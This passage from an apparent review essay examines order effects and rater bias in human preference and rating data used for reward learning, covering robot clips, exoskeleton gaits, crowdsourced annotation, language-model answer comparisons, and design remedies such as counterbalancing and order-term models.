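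A second version, in which the 50 people's reward models vote on each pair, performed best in every game. Voting should cancel one person's lapses, but not a bias that most raters share.

Five seconds is also much shorter than the windows in the walking example. The software compares moments within one attempt or on either side of a restart, and never directly compares an early attempt with a late one.

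*Boosting Feedback Efficiency of Interactive Reinforcement Learning by Adaptive Learning from Scores* (2023) describes an interface meant to keep a rater's standard consistent throughout a session. It shows the rater four earlier attempts with their scores, which the rater can revise. Two are the attempts with predicted scores closest to the new attempt's, and the other two are those with the most similar movements. A rater who has become stricter can therefore correct the old scores, but the displayed scores could act as anchors.

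### Two robots in a row

Standards may also carry over from one robot to the next. In *Use of Winsome Robots for Understanding Human Feedback (UWU)*, Eggers, Dai and Gombolay (2025) tested whether people are kinder to a cute robot. Fourteen people each judged two robots, which were the same machine with different faces on a screen. They watched four recorded attempts by each robot to pick up a soft toy and put it in a target area, pressing one key for approval and another for disapproval.

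People gave the first robot they saw an average overall rating of 3.86 out of 5, and the second 3.35. The difference is about 1.1 standard errors if the two sets of ratings are treated as independent, so it could easily be due to chance. The ratings also come from a survey about the robot in general, not from the approvals and disapprovals that would train it.

The cuteness ratings suggest a contrast effect. The averages are consistent with seven people having seen the robots in each order.

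| Robot | Cuteness when seen first | Cuteness when seen second |
|---|---|---|
| Cute face | 3.71 | 4.29 |
| Plain face | 3.14 | 2.43 |

The gap between the faces was 0.57 among the robots people saw first and 1.86 among those they saw second. Eggers and colleagues suggest that people used the first robot as a baseline for the second. But contrast raised one robot's cuteness rating and lowered the other's by a similar amount, so it doesn't obviously explain why the second robot's overall rating was lower, though boredom might.

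The study was a pilot with several other problems. The robot's gripper stopped working on the second day, which lowered people's opinions of the robot. The sessions were short, and participants did no unrelated task between the two robots to weaken their memory of the first. The result supports balancing the order in which people see different agents, but it doesn't reliably show how large the effect is.

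### Adding and merging rating classes

Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, present a method called R4 that lets the rating scale change during training. The rater puts each clip in a class, such as "bad", "neutral" or "good". At each training step, the software takes one clip from every class, ranks the clips by their predicted rewards and calculates

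loss = average of (predicted rank − rating class)².

Suppose three clips are in classes 1, 2 and 0, and the model ranks them 0, 2 and 1. The loss is (1 + 0 + 1)/3, or 0.67, and it falls to zero when the ranks match the classes. Only the order matters, so the software doesn't require a measure of how much better "good" is than "neutral".

Early in training, when most attempts are poor, R4 uses narrow classes to tell them apart. It later merges these into a broader low class and adds a new class when an attempt falls outside the existing range. Kharyal and colleagues link this to response shift, a term from medical research for changes in the standards people use to rate their own health.

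Adding a class at the top should help with the calibration problem, since a judge no longer has to save the best score for later. But it doesn't correct ratings already given by a different standard. If the rater in the walking example called the same walk "good" at attempt 5 and "bad" at attempt 25, both labels would stay in the data. Merging classes would remove the conflict only if it put both labels in the same class.

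Kharyal and colleagues show that, when ratings are noisy, R4's loss fits the average rating a clip receives. R4 therefore learns the right order if better clips get higher ratings on average. This condition can fail when the rater's standard rises. In the example, speeds of 10, 15 and 24 all get an average rating of 2.5, and R4 would build the shift in the rater's standard into the reward model.

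The tests of R4 don't show how well it handles real raters whose standards rise. In the tests where the agent learned during rating, a program assigned classes according to the true reward. In one walking task, the program's lowest classes were 10 points wide at first and 30 points wide later. This made its ratings of poor attempts less precise, but it never started rating good attempts as bad.

Eight people also rated clips of simulated robots. They could practise for as long as they liked, replay clips and extend the scale in either direction, and they used between 4 and 12 rating classes. Agents trained with R4 did clearly better than those trained with an earlier rating method. But the clips were a random sample from a finished training run, so quality did not rise steadily during the session. If the raters' standards drifted, that would add noise to the ratings but would not consistently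 penalise the better attempts.

### Remembering how a gait felt

Some attempts can't be judged by watching. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) used wearers' preferences to tune a motorised exoskeleton that moves the legs. The wearer walked with one step length, then another, and said which was more comfortable. The researchers asked wearers to compare each gait only with the previous one because they had difficulty remembering more than two.

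SeqRank also offers this way of comparing the newest attempt with the previous one, but here it reduces how much the wearer has to walk rather than how much a rater has to watch. The wearer could also suggest a longer or shorter step, and the software recorded the suggested gait as better than the current one.

Three people without mobility impairments each tried 20 gaits, which the software chose from 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. They then walked with the gaits the software rated best, middling and worst, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three ranked them in the order the software had predicted. Guessing would achieve this only once in 216 times, so the method had clearly learned something about their preferences. The test would not detect a modest order effect, though, because it compared gaits that the software had rated very differently.

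Repeating gaits gives some protection against order bias. If wearers favour the newer gait by a constant amount and try short steps, then long steps, then short steps again, the bias favours each length once and cancels out. With 15 step lengths, at least five of 20 trials must repeat an earlier length. The same bias would add up over a chain of clips that never repeat.

Memory is a bigger problem here than with video because the wearer can't replay the previous gait without walking again. The wearer may forget discomfort or remember it more clearly than an easy walk, so memory could bias the comparison for or against the earlier gait.

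The wearer's body may change as well. Unlike a clip, which looks the same on every viewing, a gait that felt awkward on the second trial may feel natural on the eighteenth, once the wearer has learned to move with the exoskeleton. Tiredness would have the opposite effect. Suppose practice makes every gait feel better by a small amount a with each trial. Comparing a gait with the one before it then favours the newer one by a, while comparing the first and twentieth trials favours the later one by 19a. Comparing neighbouring trials limits the effects of both forgetting and adaptation, but the answers alone can't show whether the wearer is getting used to the exoskeleton or prefers whatever came last.

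*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to many gait settings by searching along one line through the possible combinations at a time. With more combinations, the wearer is less likely to repeat exactly the same gait by chance, so a designer who wants repeats to check for adaptation would have to schedule them.

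## Text annotators and language-model preference data

Unlike a wearer's body, a text does not change between trials, so researchers can show the same text to many workers and measure how much each label depends on the text that came before it.

### Carry-over from the previous text

Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, analysed labels that online workers had given in four language tasks. They fitted the equation

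label = a + b × (previous label) + c × (reference label) + noise,

where the reference label, usually an expert's, stands for what the text deserves. If workers judge each text on its merits, b is zero. A positive b means assimilation, while a negative b could come from contrast or the gambler's fallacy. The table gives b for the more accurate workers.

| Task | Possible answers | b |
|---|---|---|
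| Does one sentence follow from another? | Two | −0.169 |
| Which of two events came first? | Two | −0.567 |
| How strongly does a headline express an emotion? | Mostly 0 to 100 | −0.01, not significant |
| How much of the meaning does a translation keep? | 0 to 100 | 0.030 |

The first two figures are in log-odds. A worker with an even chance of answering "yes" after a "no" would have a 46 per cent chance of answering "yes" after a "yes" in the first task and a 36 per cent chance in the second. Some workers gave every item the same label, which hides this kind of reversal. With those workers included, the estimate for the second task was +0.198 and not significant, though the paper's text calls it negative.

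In the translation task, raising the previous score by one standard deviation raised the next by about 0.03 standard deviations. An effect that small would have been undetectable in the gymnastics finals. The effect fell from 0.044 in the first third of a 100-sentence batch to 0.015 in the last third, as one would expect if workers were still calibrating at the start. Among workers whose scores had failed quality checks, the effect was 0.192 and did not decline in this way.

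Workers rated each headline for six emotions and overall tone, so six other ratings came between one anger score and the next. Mathur and colleagues suggest that this gap weakened any carry-over.

The overall pattern fits the earlier guess that binary answers encourage reversal and graded scores allow assimilation. But the tasks also differed in subject and difficulty, so the answer format may not explain the pattern.

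In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) had people score 1,000 texts from 0 (objective) to 100 (subjective). One annotator described a contrast effect. After several subjective texts in a row, they felt they might have started looking for signs of objectivity and scored the next texts as more objective. This resembles Mussweiler's account, in which a judge who looks for differences finds them. The remark is one person's impression, from an interview after the annotation, and Gailit and colleagues did not measure whether the scores showed the effect.

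### Why fifteen workers shared the same bias

Every worker on a translation batch saw the sentences in the same order, so any carry-over that they all shared would survive averaging.

Mathur and colleagues compared the scores of sentences that followed a high-scoring translation with the scores of sentences that followed a low-scoring one. The gap was 0.18 standard deviations with one worker per sentence, and still 0.12 when the scores of 15 workers were averaged.

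These gaps may be too large, because the comparison does not adjust for the quality of the later sentences. With only 12 batches of 100, each in one fixed order, better translations may have followed good ones by chance. The estimate of 0.03, however, is probably too small. Each translation's reference score was an average over workers who had seen the same order, so it already contained part of the bias that the regression was meant to find.

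Mathur and colleagues expect order effects to do little harm to comparisons between whole translation systems, because each system's output appeared in many random positions. They worry more about the scores of single sentences, which developers use to train automatic measures of translation quality.

A reward model also learns from single items. But if the order is random, a sentence's wording is unrelated to the sentence before it, so over a large dataset the bias would act mostly as noise. This does not apply to clips from an agent that is still learning, because good clips tend to follow other good clips.

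### Fewer hateful tweets later in the batch

In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) looked for drift in the labels over the whole series. They randomly divided 3,000 tweets into batches of 50. About 15 people labelled each batch, marking whether each tweet contained hate speech and whether it contained offensive language.

Annotators used both the hate-speech and offensive-language labels less often as the batch went on. The fiftieth tweet was about 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labeled hate speech, and 4.5 points less likely to be labeled offensive language. The researchers asked the two questions in five different ways, which gives ten trends. Five were significantly negative and none was significantly positive.

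Beck and colleagues suggest tiredness or boredom as the cause, but acknowledge that they can't test this with their data. The annotators might also have grown used to offensive language. The data don't show whether the early or late labels were more accurate.

The reported p-values, which are below 0.001, overstate the strength of the evidence. The standard errors are about what one would expect from 44,550 independent labels, but each tweet appeared at the same position for all of its annotators. If a few unusually hateful tweets landed near the start of their batches, everyone who labelled them would have added to the trend. Labels of the same tweet agree closely enough that accounting for this would probably more than double the standard errors. The hate-speech trend would then be less than two standard errors from zero, and the offensive-language trend just over two.

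### From the questionnaire to the trained model

The tweet labels came from an experiment on questionnaire design. In *Annotation Sensitivity*, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (2023) randomly assigned annotators to five versions of the task.

| Version | Offensive language | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Separate screens, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
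| Separate screens, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| Hate speech for the whole batch, then offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| Offensive language for the whole batch, then hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

In the last two versions, people went through the whole batch twice, answering one question on each pass. They used each label less often when its question came second. The rate for offensive language was 59.0 per cent in the first pass and 54.4 per cent in the second, and the rate for hate speech was 33.5 per cent in the first and 31.8 per cent in the second. This fits the decline within batches, though answering one question about a tweet might also change how people answer the other.

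Kern and colleagues then trained a separate language model on each version's labels for the same 2,250 tweets. They tested the models on 750 other tweets with labels from all five versions. Balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracy on tweets with and without the label) ranged from 77 to 80 per cent for offensive language and from 68 to 70 per cent for hate speech. The models also disagreed about individual tweets. Agreement between pairs of models, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, ranged from 0.68 to 0.90 for offensive language and from 0.75 to 0.84 for hate speech.

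Some of this disagreement would occur even with a single questionnaire, because different people labelled the tweets in each version. To separate the effect of the questionnaire from that of the annotators, the researchers would need models trained on labels from two groups who used the same version. If each model had learned the quirks of its questionnaire, it should also have done best on test labels from that questionnaire, but this did not happen. The study shows that the choice of questionnaire can shift the labels by several points, but it provides weaker evidence that the trained models inherit a distinctive bias from it.

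### How people compare language-model answers

Annotators most often compare two answers side by side. Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) describe a typical case from the chipmaker Nvidia in *HelpSteer2-Preference*. Annotators scored each answer on several five-point scales, then said which was better and by how much. They could not declare a tie, though they could reject both answers as invalid. Nearly every pair had three to five annotators.

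Annotators who see two answers side by side still read one first, though they can reread either before choosing. They also judge many pairs in a session, so earlier pairs could affect how strong a preference they report, even though the display resembles the standard design of independent pairs.

The pairs can also appear during a person's ordinary work. Copilot Arena (Chi, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a free extension for a popular code editor, shows programmers two ways to complete their code, one above the other. The programmer presses Tab to accept the top completion or Shift+Tab to accept the bottom one, and each acceptance counts as a vote. The median time to vote was seven seconds.

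In a second arrangement, annotators rank several answers. In *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), six online workers each ranked 13 answers to each of 50 prompts. One such ranking gives a developer labels for 78 pairs, more than most people could compare directly. A worker who reads down the list and keeps track of the best answer so far is mentally running a king-of-the-hill contest. One who slots each new answer into a sorted list is following the ranked-list design from robot learning. In both cases, one mistake can spread to several pairs, as in SeqRank, and the ranking doesn't show which comparisons the worker made.

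In the third arrangement, the person holds a conversation, and their choice at each turn affects what comes next. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 such conversations from 1,500 people born in 75 countries. In each conversation, the person wrote an opening message, received up to four answers from different models, and scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The interface recorded a number from 1 to 100 but hid it, so that earlier numbers would not act as anchors. The model with the highest score then supplied both answers at every later turn.

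The model that wins the first turn writes both answers in each later turn, so loyalty to that model can't favour one answer over the other. The first choice still has a large influence on the dataset. Conversations averaged 3.4 turns, so the first-turn winner wrote roughly two thirds of all the answers people scored. If someone picked that model because of where its answer appeared on the screen, that position determined which model wrote most of the answers they scored.

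Loyalty to an earlier choice could matter more when people compare answers from different models at every turn and the conversation continues from the chosen answer. That answer stays on the screen, and one of the new answers may resemble it. A person who has just chosen a chatty answer might choose the chatty one again, partly out of habit. This is plausible given Hu and colleagues' experiments with snacks and films, in which an open choice seemed to raise an item's appeal in later trials. A researcher could test it by continuing the same conversation from the chosen answer for some people and from the rejected one for others.

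Thumbs-up buttons are the closest equivalent of the streaming feedback that people give to robots.

### Do people favour the first answer or the second?

There are few measurements of position bias among people who judge model answers, and most have a flaw that makes them hard to interpret.

In the Nvidia data, annotators preferred the second answer in 41.6 per cent of tasks and the first in 36.5 per cent. The rest averaged out to no preference. Among tasks with a winner, the second answer won 53 per cent, an advantage of about 0.13 log-odds. With roughly 9,100 tasks, this gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But Wang and colleagues point out that stronger models may have supplied the second answer more often. The second answer also got the higher helpfulness score more often, by 39.3 to 33.9 per cent. That could be because it was better or because coming second made it look better.

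*PARIKSHA* (2024), a study of human and AI judges in several languages, used a better method, repeating 10 per cent of the pairs with the answers swapped. People gave consistent verdicts more than 90 per cent of the time on average and showed no particular lean towards either option. This rules out a large bias but not a small one. If position decided the inconsistent 10 per cent of verdicts, always in the same direction, the favoured place would win 55 per cent of the time, which is more than the lean in the Nvidia data.

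Koo and colleagues also showed people pairs in both orders. People chose the same position both times in 20 per cent of cases, counting only the position they favoured more. Someone choosing at random would pick the answer shown first both times in 25 per cent of cases, and the answer shown second both times in another 25 per cent. Without the figure for the other position, the 20 per cent could reflect either a real preference for one position or a lot of guessing.

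In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people preferred the second answer almost exactly half the time in a dataset of 27,734 comparisons. This would be strong evidence against a position bias if the answers were in random order when people voted. The paper says the positions were randomised but doesn't make clear when. If the researchers shuffled the answers after the vote, the split would be about 50 per cent even if people were biased. This problem doesn't affect the paper's finding about AI judges. All three leaned towards the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose it more than 60 per cent of the time.

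Code completions may have the opposite bias, toward the first completion, because Tab is easier to press than Shift+Tab. *Comparing Developer and LLM Biases in Code Evaluation* (2026) keeps only the Copilot Arena votes for the second completion, because users may accept the first without properly reading the other. This precaution doesn't measure the bias, and it leaves a dataset in which the second completion always wins, so anyone who trains a model on it has to shuffle the positions again. Chi and colleagues randomise which completion goes on top and record the positions, so adding an order term to their Bradley–Terry model would show how large the bias is.

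Position seems to matter more in longer lists. The question-and-answer site Stack Exchange showed answers with equal scores from oldest to newest until August 2009, when it switched to random order. *Quantifying the Impact of Cognitive Biases in Question-Answering Systems* (2019) found that an older answer was up to 30 per cent more likely to be chosen when it came first than when the order was random. The preference for the first answer grew with the number of answers on the page. People wrote these answers, and visitors could stop reading at any point, whereas a paid annotator has to rank the whole list.

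When both answers stay on the screen, the best of this evidence is compatible with a position bias of a few percentage points, but not with one of 20 points. None of these studies measured whether people favour an answer because it won an earlier comparison, which is the bias that matters most for king-of-the-hill comparisons.

### Can a rater's state bias the labels?

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) argue in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that working conditions could change what raters prefer. For example, a rater who spends weeks reading about abuse and suicide might come to favour answers that offer immediate comfort. If many raters work under the same conditions, their preferences could shift in the same direction.

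Suppose a fraction f of the labels come from raters in such a state, and the state raises the chance of choosing the comforting answer by δ. The average chance then rises by f × δ. With f at 0.2 and δ at 0.15, an answer that would have won 50 per cent of its comparisons wins 53 per cent, and the reward model learns a false gap of

log(0.53/0.47) = 0.12.

Training the language model on this reward can enlarge the effect. Developers usually add a penalty, with strength λ, for moving away from the original model. If training fully optimizes the penalized reward, a false reward gap of 0.12 multiplies the odds of the comforting answer relative to the other by exp(0.12/λ), which is 3.3 when λ is 0.1.

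Labels collected under shared conditions also provide less information than the same number of independent labels. In one of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's examples, 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, provide about as much information as 48 independent raters. The correlation makes the average less certain, but the bias of f × δ would exist even without it.

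The algebra is sound, but f, δ and the correlation are invented for illustration. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present no data from raters. Their evidence of psychological strain comes mainly from content moderation, where people remove violent and abusive posts, and they acknowledge little direct evidence about people who compare model answers. The pilot study they propose would measure emotional language in publicly available models. A positive result could not show that raters' distress was the cause, since a company may have wanted a warmer model.

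Another objection is that a general change of mood largely cancels out when a rater compares two answers. The hypothesis therefore depends on the narrower claim that distress changes the relative appeal of comforting answers. The decline in hate-speech labels doesn't support that claim, because those annotators judged tweets one at a time.

Anyone who holds the records can test this claim. A company could show raters the same pairs of answers at the start and end of a shift, assigned at random, and check whether they choose comforting answers more often after distressing work.

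### Preferences made up on the spot

Ghafouri and colleagues question whether raters always have a preference to record. They distinguish people who have no real opinion from people who, when asked, construct one from whatever considerations come to mind. The second group should be especially prone to order effects, since the previous item is especially likely to be among those considerations.

Ghafouri and colleagues draw their first evidence from Kirk and colleagues' conversations, where they found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges. In 136 of them (20 per cent), the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

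They then examined 44 of the inconsistent cases in which the prompt, answer and model were identical. They attributed 25 to the lack of a real preference and 14 to preferences constructed on the spot. These labels are interpretations based mainly on the subject matter, and nobody asked the raters why their scores had changed. For example, a changed score for a greeting counted as no preference, while a changed score for a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model counted as a constructed one.

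The second dataset contains ratings of how harmful requests are. When two requests had the same meaning but different wording, one person's ratings of them differed by more than 30 points in 16.7 per cent of cases. Inconsistent raters also judged requests less harmful overall, and removing the most inconsistent ones changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues take this as evidence that inconsistency is a directional bias. But a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the limited scale might produce the same correlation.

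Both datasets use scores from single items, while most reward models learn from choices between items. A person might score an answer 87 one day and 54 another because they use the slider differently, yet prefer it to the same alternative both times. In the Nvidia data, annotators still arrived at an overall preference in 45.5 per cent of cases where two answers had the same helpfulness score, which suggests that comparisons can reveal preferences that scores miss. If someone chooses A over B 75 per cent of the time, a Bradley–Terry model can reasonably represent this as a weak preference for A.

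Ghafouri and colleagues agree that many comparisons between concrete answers reflect stable preferences, and that a weak preference can be worth learning. They also propose checking whether answers change with order, but their main experiments test repeated and reworded items. The case for constructed preferences is therefore a good reason to look for order effects in value-laden comparisons, but it does not establish how large they are.

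## Design changes that reduce order effects

A designer can protect the reward model against a suspected order effect without knowing the effect's size. Some protections require extra answers or more of the rater's time, while others require neither. Most address only one kind of order effect. For example, randomizing which side of the screen each option appears on doesn't reduce a rater's tendency to keep favoring the option that won earlier comparisons.

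### A fresh random order for each rater

The easiest measure is to shuffle the clips separately for each rater. This addresses serial position effects and carry-over without requiring extra answers.

Randomising clip order helps only when the software combines scores from many sessions. Suppose a rater scores ten equally good clips, and whichever comes first loses 0.5 points. In a single session, shuffling only changes which clip loses the points. Over many shuffled sessions, each clip comes first about a tenth of the time, so each loses about 0.05 points on average.

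With few raters, those turns come out unevenly. Among 20 raters, each clip should come first twice, but a given clip has a 12 per cent chance of never coming first and a 13 per cent chance of doing so at least four times. A planned rotation avoids this. For four clips, these four orders are enough:

- A, B, D, C
- B, C, A, D
- C, D, B, A
- D, A, C, B

Each clip appears in every position once, so a penalty for any position cancels when the clips' average scores are compared. Each clip also follows every other clip once. If raters shift each score by a fraction k of the gap to the previous clip, as in the earlier gymnastics example, the average scores stay in the right order and the gaps between them all shrink or grow by the same proportion.

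Wang and Pananjady's circle experiment supports balancing orders, since the raw averages over all 120 possible orders ranked the circles well. In the translation task that Mathur and colleagues studied, by contrast, all the workers saw the same order, and much of the apparent carry-over remained after averaging 15 workers' scores.

Streaming queries can be shuffled only if the clips already exist. In king-of-the-hill comparisons, where the winner of each comparison faces the next clip, shuffling doesn't reduce the bias towards the incumbent. Good clips win and become incumbents in most orders, so the bias keeps favouring them.

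A randomised batch can also help correct older data. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (2026) used two waves of human ratings of AI answers, only one of which was in random order. It used all the ratings to estimate the effect of position and the average gap between the waves, then adjusted the non-randomised ratings using both estimates. This works only if the analysis accounts for any other differences between the waves.

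### Choosing the next item

Software can also choose each item to offset the influence of the rater's recent decisions. *AI-Moderated Decision-Making* (Echterhoff, Yarmand and McAuley, 2022) tested this with online workers who judged product reviews. One program estimated how strongly earlier decisions were influencing a worker, and another picked the next review to reduce that influence. Agreement with the correct answers rose by 7 per cent.

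The method requires no extra answers from raters, but it needs a program that can already estimate each item's quality. In reward learning, the obvious candidate is the reward model, which was trained on those raters' biased answers.

A simpler change is to mix strong and weak items. *AMEL* (2026) had language models judge 21 items in one conversation. When clearly positive items came first and clearly negative ones last, the answers moved steadily from "yes" to "no", and mixing the items removed this trend. But an unbiased judge would also have moved from "yes" to "no" in the first order, because the correct answers did. The answers also still leaned towards "no" overall when the items were mixed.

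### When more raters do not help

*Anchor-proofness in Voting* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) uses a mathematical model to show how order can change a group's decision. In the model, voters see the options one at a time and can approve as many as they like. They approve an option only if it is acceptable and better than everything they have already seen, so the best option so far acts as an anchor.

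In one example, two voters prefer option a and three prefer option b, but all five find both acceptable. If everyone sees a first, the two who prefer a approve only a, and the other three approve both. Option a wins by five votes to three, although most voters prefer b. The result would be the same with 5,000 voters in the same proportions.

Voters always approve their favourite, and they approve the other option only if it comes first. If each voter gets a random order, that happens half the time, so with five voters a gets 3.5 votes on average and b gets 4. Even so, a wins outright 19 per cent of the time and ties 31 per cent of the time. With 5,000 voters, b is almost certain to win, but extra voters correct the result only if they see the options in different orders.

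Fioravanti and Terzopoulou call a voting rule anchor-proof if the order of presentation can never change who wins. They prove that the only anchor-proof rules are those that pick the same winners whatever the votes. Under any other rule, a single biased voter is enough for the order to change who wins, if that voter's ballot decides the outcome in some situation.

This result concerns the worst case. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou accept that random orders can reduce anchoring on average, but argue that an election may have to be fair every time. Fitting a reward model to thousands of answers mostly requires the bias to cancel on average, so the theorem is less discouraging for reward learning. If all the clips are acceptable and the order is random, voters of this kind approve their favourite every time, their second choice half the time and their third choice a third of the time, so their average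 approval rates follow their order of preference.

### Swapping the clips within a pair

Counterbalancing within a pair addresses a preference for one side of the screen or for whichever clip plays first. Assigning places at random takes no extra answers. Showing some pairs both ways also lets the designer measure the effect, using Davidson and Beaver's model. In its original form, the chance that A wins when it has the first place is

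P(A wins) = γπ(A) / [γπ(A) + π(B)],

where π is exp(v) and γ is the advantage of going first. In log-odds, log γ is the α/2 of the earlier formula, added when A goes first and subtracted when it goes second.

Suppose A wins 140 of 200 comparisons when it goes first and 110 of 200 when it goes second. Its log-odds of winning are 0.85 and 0.20. Half their sum gives A a lead of 0.52, and half their difference gives a log γ of 0.32, so γ is about 1.4. The lead and log γ each have a margin of error of about 0.21, which is small enough to conclude that A is better and that going first helps.

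A designer who shuffles the places and then fits the standard Bradley–Terry model to the same answers would get a lead of 0.51, almost the same. Larger order effects cause larger errors. *DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) shows that win rates averaged over both orders generally don't fit any single set of Bradley–Terry values. The table shows the apparent gap between two clips after averaging.

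| True gap | Apparent gap if log γ is 0.4 | Apparent gap if log γ is 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 1.94 | 1.05 |

In the last column, two steps of 0.45 add up to 0.90, not 1.05, so the values are inconsistent as well as too small. Cai and colleagues avoid this by estimating the order term separately for each judge. They developed the method for AI judges and collected more than 410,000 judgments in both orders from 21 language models.

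They also prove that a designer can estimate the order effect without repeating any pair, as long as the comparisons form a loop in which the order terms don't cancel. Any three clips compared in all three pairings will do, because three terms that are each +1 or −1 can't add up to zero. SeqRank's tree contains no loops, so a designer can't detect an incumbent's advantage from its answers alone. A few extra comparisons would be enough if the advantage is the same for every pair.

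If the advantage varies, a single order term is too simple. Glickman lets it change with the average strength of the two competitors, replacing α with

α₀ + α₁ × [v(A) + v(B)]/2.

This version could represent raters who favour the newer of two good clips but the older of two bad ones. Glickman designed it for chess. An analysis of 11,802 decisive games found only inconclusive evidence that White's advantage grows with the players' strength.

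### Reversing the roles

A designer could reverse the roles of incumbent and challenger across two groups of raters. The first group compares clip A with a poor clip, and then B challenges the winner. The second group compares B with the same poor clip, and then A challenges the winner. If A beats B more often as the incumbent than as the challenger, raters favour incumbents. Each measurement takes two answers instead of one, because the incumbent must first beat the poor clip.

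Comparisons in which the poor clip wins can't be used, but they should be rare. The tests of SeqRank did not include reversed roles.

### Averaging both orders in language models

Researchers often ask a language model the same question twice, with the two options in opposite orders. *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that averaging the two answers made models' choices fit a consistent set of values much better. The paper suggests that a model with no preference may pick "A" every time. Averaging turns these answers into a 50–50 split, which correctly represents indifference. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) also found that position bias was concentrated among options of similar value.

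Removing position bias doesn't always make an AI judge more accurate. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) had models choose a score from a list and varied the list's order. Balancing the order improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 tests and never reduced it, but the gains came from the most biased judges.

Order effects can be very large in reward models. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order of the answers moved one existing model's test score from 75.8 to 29.6. The paper's own model, which was trained with random orders, remained stable. But the two models also differed in other ways, so randomising may not be the only reason.

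Random order also leaves the bias in each individual judgment. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) describes a model trained to compare two replies that had learned to prefer the first. If s(A, B) is the score in favour of whichever reply comes first, its two parts are

content = [s(A, B) − s(B, A)] / 2
order = [s(A, B) + s(B, A)] / 2.

The part of the score due to order was on average 1.5 times as large as the part due to content, so a score from only one order would have reflected the order more than the replies.

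Averaging the answers from both orders of a pair may work less well for people than for language models. A model can answer the second version with no memory of the first, but a person may recognise the pair and repeat their answer. Giving the two versions to different people avoids this, though differences in taste then add noise. Swapping the order within a pair also leaves in place any influence from earlier pairs in the session, which a model avoids if each question starts a new conversation.

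People's order effects may also reflect more than indifference between the options. In the direction-of-comparison experiments, preferences changed with the quality of the options, and Ghafouri and colleagues argue that raters' inconsistency is often directional, although their evidence has other explanations. However, baseball umpires were most biased on borderline pitches, much as language models are most biased between similar options. A second judgment also costs far more from a person than from an AI model.

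### How many answers it takes to find a bias

Suppose a designer wants to know whether incumbents win 55 per cent of comparisons between equally good clips, when the unbiased rate is 50 per cent. A standard test at the 5 per cent level wrongly reports a bias one time in 20 when there is none. With 80 per cent power, it finds a real bias of this size four times in five. The number of answers required is

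n = [1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)]² / (0.55 − 0.50)²
= (0.980 + 0.418)² / 0.0025
≈ 780.

| Incumbent's true win rate | Answers needed |
|---|---|
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |

Christiano and colleagues needed only 900 comparisons to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. In a project that small, testing for a modest order bias could take almost as many comparisons as training the agent, so it would be better to use protections that take little effort from the start. A company that collects hundreds of thousands of comparisons can easily run the test.

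The formula assumes independent answers. If 20 raters give 39 answers each, and answers from the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the required number of answers rises from 780 to about 2,260. Using more raters with fewer answers each reduces this increase.

Exactly equal clips are also hard to find. A designer can instead compare unequal clips with the roles reversed, but each answer then provides less information. If one clip is better by 1 log-odds, the test takes about 1,000 answers.

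### Showing the incumbent again

Raters who see their current favorite beside each new option don't have to rely on memory. The best evidence for this design comes from Hu and colleagues' experiments with snacks, films and albums, in which the order effect was no longer clear when all the items reappeared together.

This doesn't remove every advantage of the incumbent. In the same experiment, participants still tended to favour items they had openly chosen before. Replaying the incumbent so often might even make raters more attached to it.

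Replaying the previous clip for each new comparison requires no extra answers but adds viewing time. For 200 answers, the rater watches 400 clips instead of 201, as many as with independent pairs. The design still needs only 201 different trajectories, which is its main advantage. The extra time hardly matters for two-second clips, but a person testing an exoskeleton would have to walk with the previous gait again.

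If the clips have to play one after the other, playing the incumbent first may help people notice differences, since the experiments with bursts of noise suggest that they do so better when the constant item comes first. But always using this order makes it impossible to separate the effect of the incumbent's role from the effect of its position. Playing both clips at once, with the sides shuffled, avoids this trade-off.

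The same remedy works for streaming queries that compare each clip with the previous one. It doesn't apply when people rate single clips, though a designer could keep a few reference clips on screen.

### Showing the range first

Practice items help judges calibrate their scores, and the handball study by Fasold and colleagues supports showing judges the best and worst performances beforehand. Wang and Pananjady's correction can instead be applied after the scores are collected, but it can also make good rankings worse.

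*FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) reports the closest test in reward learning. The team first watched 12 people compare videos of a robot arm moving cans. One participant decided early on that the robot must never knock a can over, then saw it pick up a fallen can and changed their mind. Any earlier answers would have followed a different standard.

The labeling system FARPLS begins with pairs from groups of trajectories that differ widely. It also marks key moments for replay, shows how unusual each movement is, and encourages raters or suggests a break. Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned 42 people to use either FARPLS or a plain system that showed two videos side by side. Each person judged 105 different pairs and 10 repeated ones.

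| | Plain system | FARPLS |
|---|---|---|
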